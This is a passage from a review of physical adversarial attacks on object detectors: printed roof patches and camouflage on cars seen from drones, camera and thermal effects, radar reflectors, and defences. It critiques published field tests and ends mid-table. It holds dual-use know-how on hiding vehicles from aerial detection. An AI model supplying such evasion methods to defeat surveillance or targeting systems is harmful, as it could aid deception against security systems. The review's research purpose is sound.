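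There were also only three runs, and by the formula used earlier for the die-cast cars, three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 per cent. The slow speed probably helped the cars, which had about 22 seconds to detect each sign instead of the 4 seconds they would have had at 48 kilometres per hour.

The formula implies that fake signs should succeed more often than attempts to hide real ones. Wang and colleagues calculated both success rates for printed signs made with Zhao and colleagues' methods and tested by transfer on six detectors. Allowing for memory, the fake signs succeeded 64.2 per cent of the time and the hiding attempts 12.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the commercial cars.

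### From signs to vehicles

Attacks on vehicle recognition should also transfer weakly between models, and missing a vehicle in one frame should still differ from missing it altogether. Remembering an object's location should help much less with cars than with signs, because cars may move. A tracker can predict a moving car's position for a few seconds, but after that it needs a new detection. A drone that maps parked cars could remember their locations for longer.

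Lu and colleagues' original argument is also weaker for vehicles. A driver approaching a sign sees it from a steadily shrinking distance, but a driver following another car may stay 25 metres behind it for many minutes. A pattern that works only between 20 and 30 metres would work that whole time. The same is true for a drone that hovers or keeps pace with its target.

A vehicle also has several sides, and a flat pattern covers only one of them, so full-body camouflage covers all the paintwork. Software cannot easily work backwards through an ordinary driving simulator to find out how each patch of paint affects the detector's score. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that Zhang and colleagues, who developed the first such camouflage method, therefore trained a second network to imitate the simulator and detector together. They then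 searched for a camouflage that gave a low score on the imitation. Later methods mostly use renderers that software can work backwards through. These give less control over the scene, according to *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), and *RAUCA* (2024) notes that they tend to miss effects such as shadows.

Most of the evidence comes from simulators. In *FCA* (2021), detectors missed rendered cars with full-body camouflage or classified them as other objects. In *ACTIVE* (2023), Suryanto, Kim and colleagues designed a texture that fits any vehicle, and they report that it also affected segmentation models. But in Phute and colleagues' simulated flyover, described earlier, no such texture hid the car reliably. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that, in synthetic overhead images, unrestricted textures were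 highly effective, but textures that someone could realistically apply were less so. Changing the vehicle's shape as well restored most of the lost effectiveness.

Physical tests in this field often use toy or model cars. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a test in which the experimenters printed a picture of the camouflaged car, cut out the texture and stuck it on a toy. A larger test, in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), used seven 1:12 scale models of an electric Audi, six with different camouflages and one without. The experimenters took 4,032 photographs from many directions, in sunlight, shade and darkness, which makes this a good test of whether printed colours survive changes of light.

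The experiment tests distance much less well. The stated camera distances are 5 and 10 centimetres, equivalent to 0.6 and 1.2 metres from a real car. A phone that close could hardly fit a model about 40 centimetres long into the picture, so the figures may be misprints. Even at ten times those distances, the test would cover only the last 12 metres of an approach, where the camouflage appears sharpest. The experimenters did not wrap a full-size car and drive towards it, so their photographs cannot show how long the camouflage would hide a real car from a tracker.

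## Printed patterns on full-size cars, filmed from the air

Few groups have printed a pattern for a full-size vehicle and filmed it from high above. The two main field tests reached opposite conclusions. Du and colleagues judged printed patterns a realistic threat to car detectors, but Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues called their own patterns "entirely ineffective" in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022).

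| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Three cars | One Jeep |
| Camera | On a building at 40 m, on a drone at 60 m | On a drone, mostly at 122 m (400 feet) |
| Largest roof pattern | 1.19 by 0.84 m | 1.22 by 1.22 m |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Four versions of Faster R-CNN |
| Images used to compute the pattern | The same places from the same heights | Existing collections of aerial, satellite and drone images |
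| Purpose of the pattern | To lower objectness scores | To cause detection errors of any kind |
| How the team judged success | Average score over all frames | Looking at frames |
| Printed size-matched control | None | None |

### Roof patches in a street and a car park

Du and colleagues trained YOLOv3 to find cars in COWC, a public collection of aerial photographs. The detector reached an mAP of 0.50. They then photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building and a car park from a drone. They computed separate patterns for each place, printed them on coated paper, fitted them to the cars and filmed both places again.

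Two videos of a street never match frame for frame, so the team compared averages. Their objectness score ratio is a car's mean objectness score over all frames with the pattern, divided by its mean over all frames without it. A ratio of 1 means the pattern had no effect, and a lower ratio means a stronger attack. For roof patches, the ratio ranged from 0.197 to 0.343 in the street and from 0.208 to 0.746 in the car park. The table gives every result, with blanks where no test was run.

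| Car and conditions | Roof patch, street | Roof patch, car park | Strips around the car, street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, parked, sun | 0.251 | 0.509 | 0.429 |
| Grey, parked, shade | 0.255 | | |
| Grey, moving | 0.343 | | |
| White, parked, sun | 0.285 | 0.746 | 0.748 |
| White, parked, shade | 0.197 | | |
| White, moving | 0.286 | | |
| Blue, parked, shade | | 0.208 | |

In the moving tests, the car was driving while the camera stayed on a building. The white car's ratio was almost the same as when it was parked in the sun, and the grey car's rose from about 0.25 to 0.34.

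The ratio sets limits on the share of frames in which the detector missed the car, though it does not give the exact share. For the white car in the shade, the ratio was 0.197. Because no score can exceed 1, the average score with the patch was at most 0.197, so at most 39 per cent of frames can have scored 0.5 or more. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 therefore missed this car in at least 61 per cent of frames. The same reasoning gives at least 31 per cent for the moving grey car. The white car in the car park was much easier to find. If its score averaged 0.9 without the patch, it averaged 0.67 with it, and the detector must still have found the car in more than a third of frames.

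Du and colleagues also define a more direct measure, the normalised detection rate. It is the share of frames in which the detector finds the car with the pattern, divided by the share in which it finds the car without the pattern. They plot this rate against the score threshold, and it too differs markedly from car to car.

Before printing the patterns, the researchers pasted them into test photographs and measured the average percentage drop in the cars' scores, which they call the average objectness reduction rate. Subtracting this rate from 100 per cent gives the share of the score that remains, which is roughly comparable with the ratio for the printed patterns.

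| Pattern and place | Score left, computed pattern pasted in | Score left, random pattern pasted in | Score left, computed pattern printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, street | 29% | 71% | 20–34% |
| Roof, car park | 12% | 49% | 21%, 51% and 75% |
| Strips around the car, street | 19% | 78% | 43% and 75% |

The roof patch in the street worked as well, or nearly as well, in print as it had digitally, which is unusual among the attacks described so far. In the car park, the printed patch was weaker than the digital version on all three cars. On two of them it did no better than a digitally pasted random pattern, so covering the roof with any patterned sheet might have had the same effect. Settling this would require a printed random pattern as a control, but the random patterns were tested only digitally. The street results are much harder to explain by the covering of the roof alone.

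In the same light, the printed strips were clearly weaker than the printed roof patch on both cars. On the white car, they reduced the score by only about as much as random strips had in the digital tests. Woo and Lee point to the difficulty of laying out the strips exactly and to changes of viewpoint, which alter how the strips line up with the car.

In the same sunlight, the grey and white cars both had higher ratios in the car park than in the street. The car park camera was 20 metres higher, but the cameras and patterns also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the loss came from height.

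### A Jeep in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the Californian desert. In some of the 22 videos, the drone climbed, descended or swooped towards the Jeep. Sun glared off the bodywork, the wheels raised dust, and trees sometimes hid part of the vehicle.

All four versions of the detector were first trained on COCO, the collection of everyday photographs. The version with no further training scored an mAP of 0.00 on aerial photographs. The one trained further on xView, a collection of satellite images with 60 classes of object, scored 0.05. The winner of the xView competition had scored 0.28. The version trained further on COWC scored 0.45, and the one trained further on drone photographs of a Humvee in the Californian desert scored 0.71. These scores use the stricter mAP and come from earlier test images. The team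 reports no detection rate for the Jeep in the new videos, with or without a pattern.

The researchers therefore judged the printed patterns qualitatively. They looked for frames in which a pattern worked as intended and found none. Their aerial examples of the printed patterns all show output from the xView version of the detector, which labels the Jeep a haul truck in one frame, a truck in another and a building in a close-up. It also detects many nonexistent objects in the background.

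They then checked for a printing mistake. In phone photographs taken close to the printed sheets, the detector reported many false objects on the patterns, as intended, and none on a plain white wall. A pattern pasted digitally into a desert frame also worked. But in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several printed patterns attached, the patterns didn't have this effect. These checks are also single examples, but they make a simple printing fault unlikely.

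### Why the results differ

Du and colleagues computed their patterns to hide cars by lowering the highest objectness score in the image, whereas Hartnett and colleagues used a method that increased the detector's total error, mainly by filling the patch with false detections. They acknowledge that such a pattern makes little sense on a vehicle someone wants to hide, because it replaces one detection with several. They put it on the Jeep so that it would pass in front of many backgrounds, and they also laid patterns on the ground along the route.

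In digital tests on the Humvee images, the larger pattern cut the detector's mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, but average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found nearly all the Humvees it had found before, but it also produced many false alarms. Even a printed copy that worked perfectly might therefore not have hidden the Jeep from this version of the detector. However, the printed patterns did not produce false alarms, so what they were designed to do cannot fully explain why they failed.

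A mismatch in size probably explains more. The smaller xView pattern was 160 pixels wide in satellite images at 30 centimetres per pixel, so it represented a square 48 metres across. The printed sheet was 1.2 metres across, one-fortieth the width. If the drone's camera had the same field of view as the virtual camera used earlier, the sheet spanned only about 11 pixels in a frame shot from 122 metres. Hartnett and colleagues found that shrinking the pattern or the picture to 89.5 per cent of its original size was enough to remove the effect in a digital example.

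They had computed one pattern over random sizes, from half to double the original, and it did no better. Even the smallest size, about 80 pixels wide, was some seven times the width of the sheet in the video. They did not vary the size of the other patterns. Du and colleagues, by contrast, pasted their patterns at roughly the size they would have in the scene, and randomly varied size, rotation, brightness and contrast. A size mismatch would also explain why the printed sheets worked in close-up phone photographs, where they filled much more of the picture.

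Du and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing the location. Their patterns only had to work against the road surface, parked cars and camera height of one site, and they tested the patterns there. An attacker could do the same to protect a particular car park, but not to protect a vehicle that travels through unfamiliar country. The desert test is closer to the second case.

Height must have made the desert attack harder. With the same lens, a vehicle filmed from 122 metres appears half as long as it does from 60 metres, and a third as long as from 40. But the patterns also failed in a close-up from the drone and in the phone photograph of the Jeep, so too few pixels at 122 metres cannot be the whole explanation. The printed sheets were larger than the ones that worked in the street, so they were not too small.

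The type of detector is a less likely explanation, because Faster R-CNN was vulnerable to the pasted patches in EVD4UAV and to printed stop signs filmed from a moving car. The RAND team's own patterns also worked against it in digital tests.

Sunlight may have affected the results, but the evidence is mixed. In the street, the grey car's ratio was the same in sun and shade, and the white car's was somewhat worse in sun. The car park patch did best on the only car in the shade, but that was also the only test of the blue car. No one has measured the effect of dust or desert glare.

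The quality of the detector affects what each test can show. Before attacking their detector, Du and colleagues checked by hand that it found real cars in both places. The xView version was poor even on satellite images. A 4.5-metre car was about 15 pixels long in its training images and about 39 in the desert footage, under the same assumption about the lens. A detector this far from its training conditions is often easier to disturb with any covering, as the pasted tests on drone images showed, so its weakness does not readily explain why the attack failed. But that weakness does make the example frames a poor guide to how the attack would affect a good detector. The COWC and Humvee versions were much better, and the team says it saw the same failure with every pattern it printed, but it gives no counts for them.

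The two studies are compatible. A pattern computed for one place, at the right size and against a known detector, lowered that detector's scores in the street, while patterns computed on other images at the wrong size had no visible effect in the desert. Filming one pattern from both 60 and 122 metres, beside a printed random pattern, would help separate the effect of height from the other causes, but neither group did this.

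In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues use the drone tests to support their conclusion that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies, and that cheaper, ordinary methods of deception often work better. The desert test supports the narrower point that a pattern which works digitally can fail completely in the field. It is weak evidence about what a better-prepared attacker could do, and it did not compare the patterns with ordinary camouflage.

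The report also lists the attacker's need to know about the target system as an obstacle, but its own digital experiment suggests that this obstacle can be small. A simple classifier of small photographs was right 73 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 8 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge of it, and to 18 per cent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. These attacks changed pixels directly, so they avoided the difficulties of printing and filming.

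### Synthetic weather in the computation

Patterns used outdoors have to work in changing weather, but Du and colleagues found that including weather in the computation made their patterns weaker by their objectness measure. They simulated weather with software that adds snow, rain, fog and autumn colours to photographs and changes the brightness of the sun. On ordinary images, the roof patch for the street lowered scores by 71 per cent when computed without weather and by 60 per cent when computed with it. On images with synthetic weather, the figures were 62 and 56 per cent. For the car park, including weather reduced the effect from 88 to 86 per cent on ordinary images and from 77 to 69 per cent on weathered ones.

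Woo and Lee repeated the digital work with the same type of detector and described the weather step in detail. For each image, the software pastes in the pattern and then randomly applies one of seven treatments to the whole picture, including the pattern: brighter, darker, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change. Woo and Lee suggest that different kinds of weather favour different changes during the search for a better pattern, and that haze or rain can hide part of the pattern. Some of the treatments are extreme. The darker setting multiplies the picture's lightness by a random number between 0 and 1, so one darkened image in ten keeps less than a tenth of its lightness. The detector would probably find few cars in such an image even without the pattern, so the image is of little use in the search.

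The objectness scores agree with the earlier result, but the mAP figures show the opposite. In the table, a larger score drop and a lower mAP both mean a stronger attack.

| Pattern and test images | Score drop, no weather in computation | Score drop, weather in computation | mAP, no weather in computation | mAP, weather in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, ordinary images | 72.6% | 53.8% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
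| Strips on three sides, ordinary images | 85.5% | 79.4% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Strips on two sides, ordinary images | 67.4% | 66.5% | 10.9% | 5.5% |
| Roof, weathered images | 64.1% | 54.4% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Strips on three sides, weathered images | 78.0% | 71.8% | 9.5% | 6.6% |
| Strips on two sides, weathered images | 62.4% | 59.4% | 13.5% | 12.3% |

In all six comparisons, the patterns computed with weather lowered scores less than those computed without it but left the detector with a lower mAP, so which patterns do more damage depends on the measure. Woo and Lee conclude that weather does not help and describe the two measures as consistent. Both measures do show that every computed pattern does serious damage, since mAP without any pattern was 56.2 per cent on ordinary images and 34.2 per cent on weathered ones.

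Both can be right, because the average drop in score doesn't determine how many cars are missed. Suppose a detector has a threshold of 0.5 and gives each of ten cars a score of 0.9. One pattern cuts seven of the scores to zero and leaves the other three unchanged, so the average drop is 70 per cent and the detector misses seven cars. A second pattern cuts all ten scores to 0.45, so the average drop is 50 per cent and the detector misses all ten. mAP also depends on how many false alarms score higher than real cars, and on how closely the predicted boxes fit the cars.

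In the original study, Du and colleagues also plotted precision against recall, and average precision was lower for the patterns computed without weather, in agreement with their objectness measure. Two very similar experiments therefore rank the patterns differently by average precision. The differences in Woo and Lee's mAP are at most about five points, and each figure appears to come from a single computed pattern, so chance differences between searches might account for them. The objectness results agree across both studies, but it is still unclear whether including weather in the computation helps to hide more cars.

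None of this has been tested outdoors. Du and colleagues printed only patterns computed without accounting for weather, and filmed them in sun and shade.

### One field test counted twice

Woo and Lee's paper also has a table of results for printed patterns, with objectness score ratios from 0.197 to 0.748, but these are reprinted from the earlier field test by Du and colleagues. The caption credits them, and all eleven values are the same. The frame totals match too. Du and colleagues filmed 4,699 frames with patterns and 526 without in the street, which add up to the 5,225 that Woo and Lee report, and the car park total of 2,126 is the sum of the original 1,084 and 1,042.

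Shrestha and colleagues later treated Woo and Lee's paper as new evidence, counting it and the paper by Hartnett and colleagues as two independent studies that found patterns weaker in print. They argue that this makes a real gap between simulation and print more plausible. They also cite Du and colleagues as having shown that patterns do work in print, so they use the same measurements as evidence both that printed attacks work and that such attacks work much less well than digital ones.

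The measurements partly support both readings, since the strips and the car park patches were less effective when printed, while the street roof patch was not. Of the two studies, only Hartnett and colleagues' provides independent evidence of a gap between digital and printed performance on full-size cars filmed from above. Shrestha and colleagues' own test used die-cast vehicles and was too small to confirm a gap.

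### Newer tests

Kong and colleagues put a pattern 2 centimetres square on the roof of a model car and photographed the car to imitate the view from a drone at 30 to 60 metres. On grass, the detector's mAP was 27.4 per cent with their pattern and 30.8 per cent with the 2023 patch they used as a baseline.

In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) flew drones over real cars with foam boards on their roofs. The boards were 1.2 metres square, almost exactly the size of the sheet on the Jeep, and carried patterns meant to work against both ordinary and infrared cameras. The researchers computed these patterns on drone images showing vehicles at many different sizes. In their example frames from the ordinary camera, the detector misses the car at distances from 10 to 80 metres. They report working ranges of 10 to 90, 10 to 100 and 20 to 90 metres for three patterns, at angles of up to 50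 or 60 degrees between the board and the camera.

This fits the view that the size mismatch was a main cause of the failure in the desert. However, the ranges come without success rates, and Long and colleagues describe their physical evaluation as qualitative. A detector might also miss an ordinary car at the far end of such a range, so the ranges would be easier to interpret alongside the detection rate for cars with bare roofs at each distance.

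Long and colleagues also compare their pattern with plain boards in five colours, a control that both older field tests lacked. On the ordinary camera, the plain boards hid cars 2.9 to 5.5 per cent of the time and the computed pattern 71.5 per cent. Long and colleagues present this as a real-world result, but they report the same 71.5 per cent for patterns pasted digitally into their own drone images and tested on YOLOv5. The comparison may therefore have been done digitally and illustrated with photographs. If it was done with printed patterns, it is the best evidence so far that the computed pattern matters more than the covering itself.

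In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a whole Peugeot 307 in printed matt film and photographed it outdoors from all sides, at ground level and from a rooftop about two storeys up. The camouflage measurably affected several detectors, but much less than in digital tests. They attribute the loss partly to the detectors' robustness and the surroundings, and partly to the transfer of the pattern from computer to car. The transfer probably caused a substantial part of the loss, because they had computed the pattern for a car of a different shape. They had to stretch it panel by panel to fit the Peugeot, then enlarge the design, which was made for a 1:24 scale model, using software that fills in missing detail. Most drone footage is also filmed from far higher than two storeys, so the test provides little evidence about views from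 40 metres or more.

None of these field tests relates its results to the drone's speed, its vibration or the camera's exposure time. Du and colleagues' street camera stood on a building, and their drone kept a fixed height above parked cars. The RAND drone followed the Jeep, which reduces blur on the vehicle. Even the street results for moving cars are hard to interpret without the exposure time. A car at 30 kilometres per hour moves 8 millimetres in 1/1000 of a second and 14 centimetres in 1/60. The longer exposure would smear each point of a 1.19-metre roof pattern across about an eighth of the pattern's length, while the shorter one would have almost no effect.

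## Tests that change the camera or the type of sensor

An attacker who prints a pattern for a car roof rarely knows which camera will fly over it. Different cameras record the same ink as somewhat different pixel values. The printed colours hardly show in a thermal image, and a radar image contains no colours.

### One scene through two visible-light cameras

Manufacturers use different dyes in their colour filters, so two cameras record the same red ink as different proportions of red, green and blue. White balance, the correction for the colour of the light, differs too. If one camera multiplies red by 2.0 and another by 1.8, the second records every red cell of a pattern 10 per cent weaker.

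Noise depends mainly on how much light each pixel gathers. The random variation in a photon count is about the square root of the count, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 1 per cent from frame to frame, and one that collects 100 varies by about 10 per cent. Small sensors gather less light, so their cameras tend to smooth pictures more, which blends neighbouring cells of a pattern. Sharpening exaggerates the edges that remain. Automatic exposure can push the palest cells to the maximum value, erasing the differences between them. JPEG compression often stores colour at half the resolution of brightness, so a roof pattern 36 pixels wide may keep only 18 by 18 separate colour values.

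Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, tested how much these differences affect adversarial patches. They used two ordinary cameras and four phones to photograph a person carrying printed patches, then ran the detector YOLOv5 on the pictures. The targets were people at close range, but the cameras would process a picture of a car in the same way. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which each patch hid the person, with 20 pictures per camera.

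| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thys and colleagues' 2019 patch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| New patch, no camera model | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| New patch, random camera settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| New patch, worst-case camera settings | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 |

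The 2019 patch hid the person in 7 of 20 Canon pictures and in none of the iPhone pictures. The difference is probably not due to chance, although pictures from the same session resemble each other and so are not fully independent.

For the last row, Wei and colleagues trained a network to imitate a camera's processing, with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise reduction. Their software alternately changed the patch to hide the person and changed the settings to make the person reappear. Varying the settings at random instead did not help, giving an average success rate of 68 per cent, against 70 per cent with no camera model. Searching for the settings that most weakened the patch raised the rate to 96 per cent. Even without a camera model, their patch did far better than the 2019 patch, which averaged 17.5 per cent, so the choice of camera explains only part of the older patch's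 weakness.

In Wei and colleagues' digital tests, the 2019 patch's success rate rose from 19.7 per cent to between 22.9 and 38.3 per cent under four simulated camera settings, although they argue that camera processing naturally weakens attacks. Random noise also hid more people than it had before the processing, so the processing had made some people harder to detect even without the patch.

An attacker can exploit the differences between cameras. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes an attack that makes a classifier mislabel images of a scene produced by one camera's processing, while the same classifier is not fooled by images from another's. Checking a suspicious pattern with a second camera could therefore miss the problem.

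None of the vehicle field tests described earlier changed only the camera. In Hartnett and colleagues' desert test, the printed sheets worked in phone photographs but failed in drone video, which was also shot from a different distance.

### Thermal infrared

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm, so it also works at night. The power that a square metre of surface emits is

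j = εσT⁴,

where T is the temperature above absolute zero, σ is a constant, and ε is the emissivity, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the surface emits. Ordinary paints of any colour mostly have an emissivity of about 0.9, so a printed pattern at an even temperature is almost invisible. Warming a surface from 27 to 37 °C raises its emission by 14 per cent.

Colour can still act indirectly, because dark areas absorb more sunlight and warm up. The foam boards that Long and colleagues flew drones over rely on this effect. It should fade after sunset or under thick cloud.

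According to *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection* (Chen and Chu, 2024), the first infrared attacks targeted detectors of people and used small light bulbs or warming and cooling pastes. Chen and Chu doubt that such materials would work against aerial detectors, because targets are small in infrared images taken from the air. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) tested a patch on vehicles, against a detector for aerial images. The patch is insulating material that blocks the heat behind it, and software determines its shape and position. In a video from various angles and distances, the detector missed the vehicle in 696 of 750 frames, or 92.8 per cent. That is one of the highest rates for any physical test on a vehicle, but it comes from a single video and includes any misses that a plain sheet of the same insulation would have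 caused.

Heat-based patterns change with sun and wind, so *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) varies emissivity instead. It divides a round patch like a dartboard and fills each section with one of about 20 industrial materials. Polished aluminium (emissivity 0.15) looks cold in the infrared image, and ceramic (0.90) looks hot. Because the materials can't be varied in small steps, the method searches for combinations with an evolutionary algorithm instead of using the detector's gradients.

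In simulated tests on DroneVehicle images, the patch hid 64 to 82 per cent of vehicles from five detectors, while random patches hid 2 to 11 per cent. Patches computed against the other four detectors hid 36 to 41 per cent of vehicles from YOLOv11, the newest of the five. In simulated snow, desert and night scenes, the patch's success rate was 54 to 59 per cent.

Huang and colleagues argue that changes in temperature brighten or darken the whole pattern but preserve its relative contrast. That holds for emission alone. An opaque surface also reflects whatever radiation it does not absorb, and a roof reflects the sky. If the sky radiates like a surface at temperature Tₛ, the difference between two materials on the same roof is

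(ε₁ − ε₂)σ(T⁴ − Tₛ⁴).

On a roof at 27 °C, the radiation leaving aluminium and ceramic differs by 203 watts per square metre under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −33 °C, but by only 44 under low cloud at 17 °C. Huang and colleagues' pattern could therefore fade on an overcast night. They acknowledge reflection but assume that emission dominates. This is wrong for the aluminium pieces, which are meant to look cold and reflect more than twice as much as they emit even under the clear sky.

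### How radar forms a picture

Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) sends radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes from a long stretch of flight, as if one antenna had been that long. To separate two points a distance d apart along the flight path, the stretch must be about

L = λR/2d,

where λ is the wavelength and R the distance to the ground. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres and a distance of 5 kilometres, resolving 30 centimetres takes 250 metres of flight, or 2.5 seconds at 100 metres per second.

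Forming the image requires knowing the antenna's path over those 2.5 seconds to within a few millimetres. If the aircraft strays 7.5 millimetres towards the target, a quarter of a wavelength, the round trip shortens by half a wavelength and the new echoes cancel the earlier ones instead of adding to them. An unmeasured curve in the path smears each point along the direction of flight, and vibration can add faint copies on either side. Motion sensors and later processing correct much of this. Errors also occur when the target moves. A car driving towards this radar at 5 metres per second would appear about 250 metres from its true position.

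### Changed pixels and changed scenes in radar tests

Most radar attack studies use MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The images are already in focus, so tests that start from them cannot show how motion errors would affect an attack.

Changing an image's pixels directly is a very effective way to make a classifier fail. In *Adversarial attack on GNN-based SAR image classifier* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023), changing each pixel by less than 3/255 of its range reduced accuracy on 2,425 images from 99.09 to 11.79 per cent. Changes designed to fool one model also work against other models. *MAS-PD* reports an average success rate of 68.82 per cent across transformer-based classifiers, compared with at most 50 per cent for earlier methods.

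Someone protecting a real vehicle has to place reflecting objects near it, as *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) points out, because they cannot edit the radar's pixels. The usual choice is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a pulse straight back. Chen and Chu cite work in which a reflector one foot wide appears on radar as a target of 500 square metres, bright enough to obscure objects beside it.

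Researchers have mostly simulated such reflectors. In *SAIPAS*, an attacker with full access to one classifier used four reflectors to fool it 69.1 per cent of the time over a continuous range of viewing angles. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) gives the attacker less access, computing attacks on synthetic radar images and testing them on measured ones. Attacks that added three reflecting points succeeded 26.25 per cent of the time on average against three models, and an improved method raised this to 35.25 per cent.

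*SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) alters how the vehicle's own surfaces reflect instead of adding objects, and reports that classifiers misidentify the altered vehicle from several viewpoints. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) reports that defences based on pixel attacks were almost useless against added reflecting points.

### Where 76.01 and 60.28 per cent come from

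Chen and Chu, in *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection*, write that attacks fool neural networks 76.01 per cent of the time on radar images and 60.28 per cent on optical ones. These figures seem to show that networks are easier to fool on radar images. Chen and Chu credit the figures to *An Empirical Study of Adversarial Examples on Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (2021), which tested eight classifiers on six sets of images. Its abstract gives the radar figure but not the optical one.

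According to the same abstract, the attacks succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time in all 48 combinations of classifier and image set, so the average of 76.01 per cent cannot describe direct attacks. It almost certainly describes transfer, meaning how often images altered to fool one classifier also fooled another. The review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) gives the same interpretation and reports that altered radar images transferred better than optical ones.

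Even when used only to compare transfer, the figures provide little evidence about finding vehicles, because the attacks changed pixels, the models were classifiers, and only one of the six image sets, MSTAR, consists of vehicles. The others show land use and other scenes. The radar and optical sets also differ in resolution and classes, so the 16-point gap may not be due to the sensor.

### Combining sensors

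Chen and Chu propose averaging the results of optical, infrared and radar detectors, with weights that depend on the weather. In their test, the average found the target in nine of ten trials, compared with five for optical, six for infrared and eight for radar alone. But they analysed no images; they drew each sensor's detection probability at random, mostly from a range centred near 50 per cent, and counted the target as found if the probability was above 45 per cent. When numbers usually lie above a threshold, their average will exceed it more often than the individual numbers do, whatever the sensors are. With a threshold of 55 per cent, averaging would have made the result worse.

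Tests on real image pairs mostly use DroneVehicle, which *Drone-based RGB-Infrared Cross-Modality Vehicle Detection via Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020) introduced. It has 28,439 pairs of visible and infrared drone images, taken by day and night. The two cameras have separate lenses and may not expose at the same moment, so a car can appear in slightly different places in the two images. At 15 metres per second and a distance of 40 metres, a lag of 1/30 of a second shifts the virtual camera's image by 8.9 pixels, and rotation at 10 degrees per second can add another 4.1. Vibration adds to the mismatch only if the cameras expose at different times or their mount flexes.

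Newer detectors try to correct for misalignment between visible and infrared images. *EGM-Det* (2026) estimates local offsets between the two images and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable at each point. The paper also corrects DroneVehicle labels that disagreed between the two images, so some apparent detector errors in earlier tests may have been label errors.

Adding a second sensor helps against an attacker who targets only the first. In Zhu, Ming and colleagues' *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026), a basic patch hid 32.3 per cent of DroneVehicle targets from COMO, a detector that combines visible and infrared images. When the patch also altered the infrared image, it hid 53.1 per cent. The patches were added digitally, and a neural network estimated how the printed colours would look in infrared, so a real patch might look quite different.

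Zhu and colleagues used software to cut the vehicle out of an infrared image, fill the hole and paste the vehicle back a short distance away, at most 12 pixels in each direction for the smallest objects. Adding this shift to a camouflaged patch raised the attack's success rate from 44.2 to 60.2 per cent. Against YOLOv8, the full attack removed 93.7 per cent of detections at the vehicle's original position, but only 78.4 per cent of vehicles went undetected at both positions, because the detector still found some at the new one.

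A patch cannot shift a car's heat signature sideways. Zhu and colleagues say the shift models timing differences between the cameras, and its size is realistic, since a lag of one frame can produce a shift of 13 pixels. But such a lag moves the road and the parked cars together, and alignment software can measure and undo that movement. Their edit instead moves one vehicle against a fixed background. With the same lag, a car driving at 30 kilometres per hour would shift by only about 5 pixels relative to the road. They also give no result for shifted vehicles without a patch, which would show how many detections are lost to ordinary misalignment.

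## Tests of defences

*IPG* (2025) divides defences into three families: robust training, which trains the detector to cope with patches; detection and removal, which cleans the image before detection; and certified defence, which processes the image in a way that limits what any patch of a given size can do. Researchers have mostly tested these defences on close-range photographs of people and everyday objects. In drone images, a car may be only 20 to 80 pixels long and the patch on its roof smaller still, which makes each kind of defence harder.

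### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, software computes a patch that hides objects from a detector, then adjusts the detector until it finds them again. It repeats this many times, each time computing a new patch against the adjusted detector. Against one adversarial texture, *PBCAT* (2025), a version of this method, improved detection accuracy by 29.7 per cent over earlier defences.

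Adversarial training needs many labelled images, and aerial teams often have few. Height, camera and lighting differ from site to site, so each site needs its own hand-labelled set. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) designed a defence for teams with fewer than 1,000 training images. They also tried ordinary adversarial training on such small sets and report that it was unstable and consistently worked badly, but they give no numbers.

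ARMOR places patches of random noise, rather than computed patches, in the middle of each labelled car. Training has three phases, starting with ordinary fine-tuning on photographs from the site. The second phase blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes so that the detector learns from the cars rather than their surroundings. A detector trained only this way tends to report anything that isn't black, so the third phase mixes the original photographs back in. In use, the detector receives ordinary images.

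The main test uses Du and colleagues' footage of a side street, filmed from above by a fixed camera. The first 780 frames were for training and the last 63 for testing. The detector was YOLOv3, and the measure was its average objectness score for the cars. Each cell in the table gives the result for ordinary fine-tuning first, then for ARMOR. The attacker computed the transfer patch against the original detector, without knowing about the defence, and the defence-aware patch with full access to the defended detector.

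| Test | No patch | Transfer patch | Defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|
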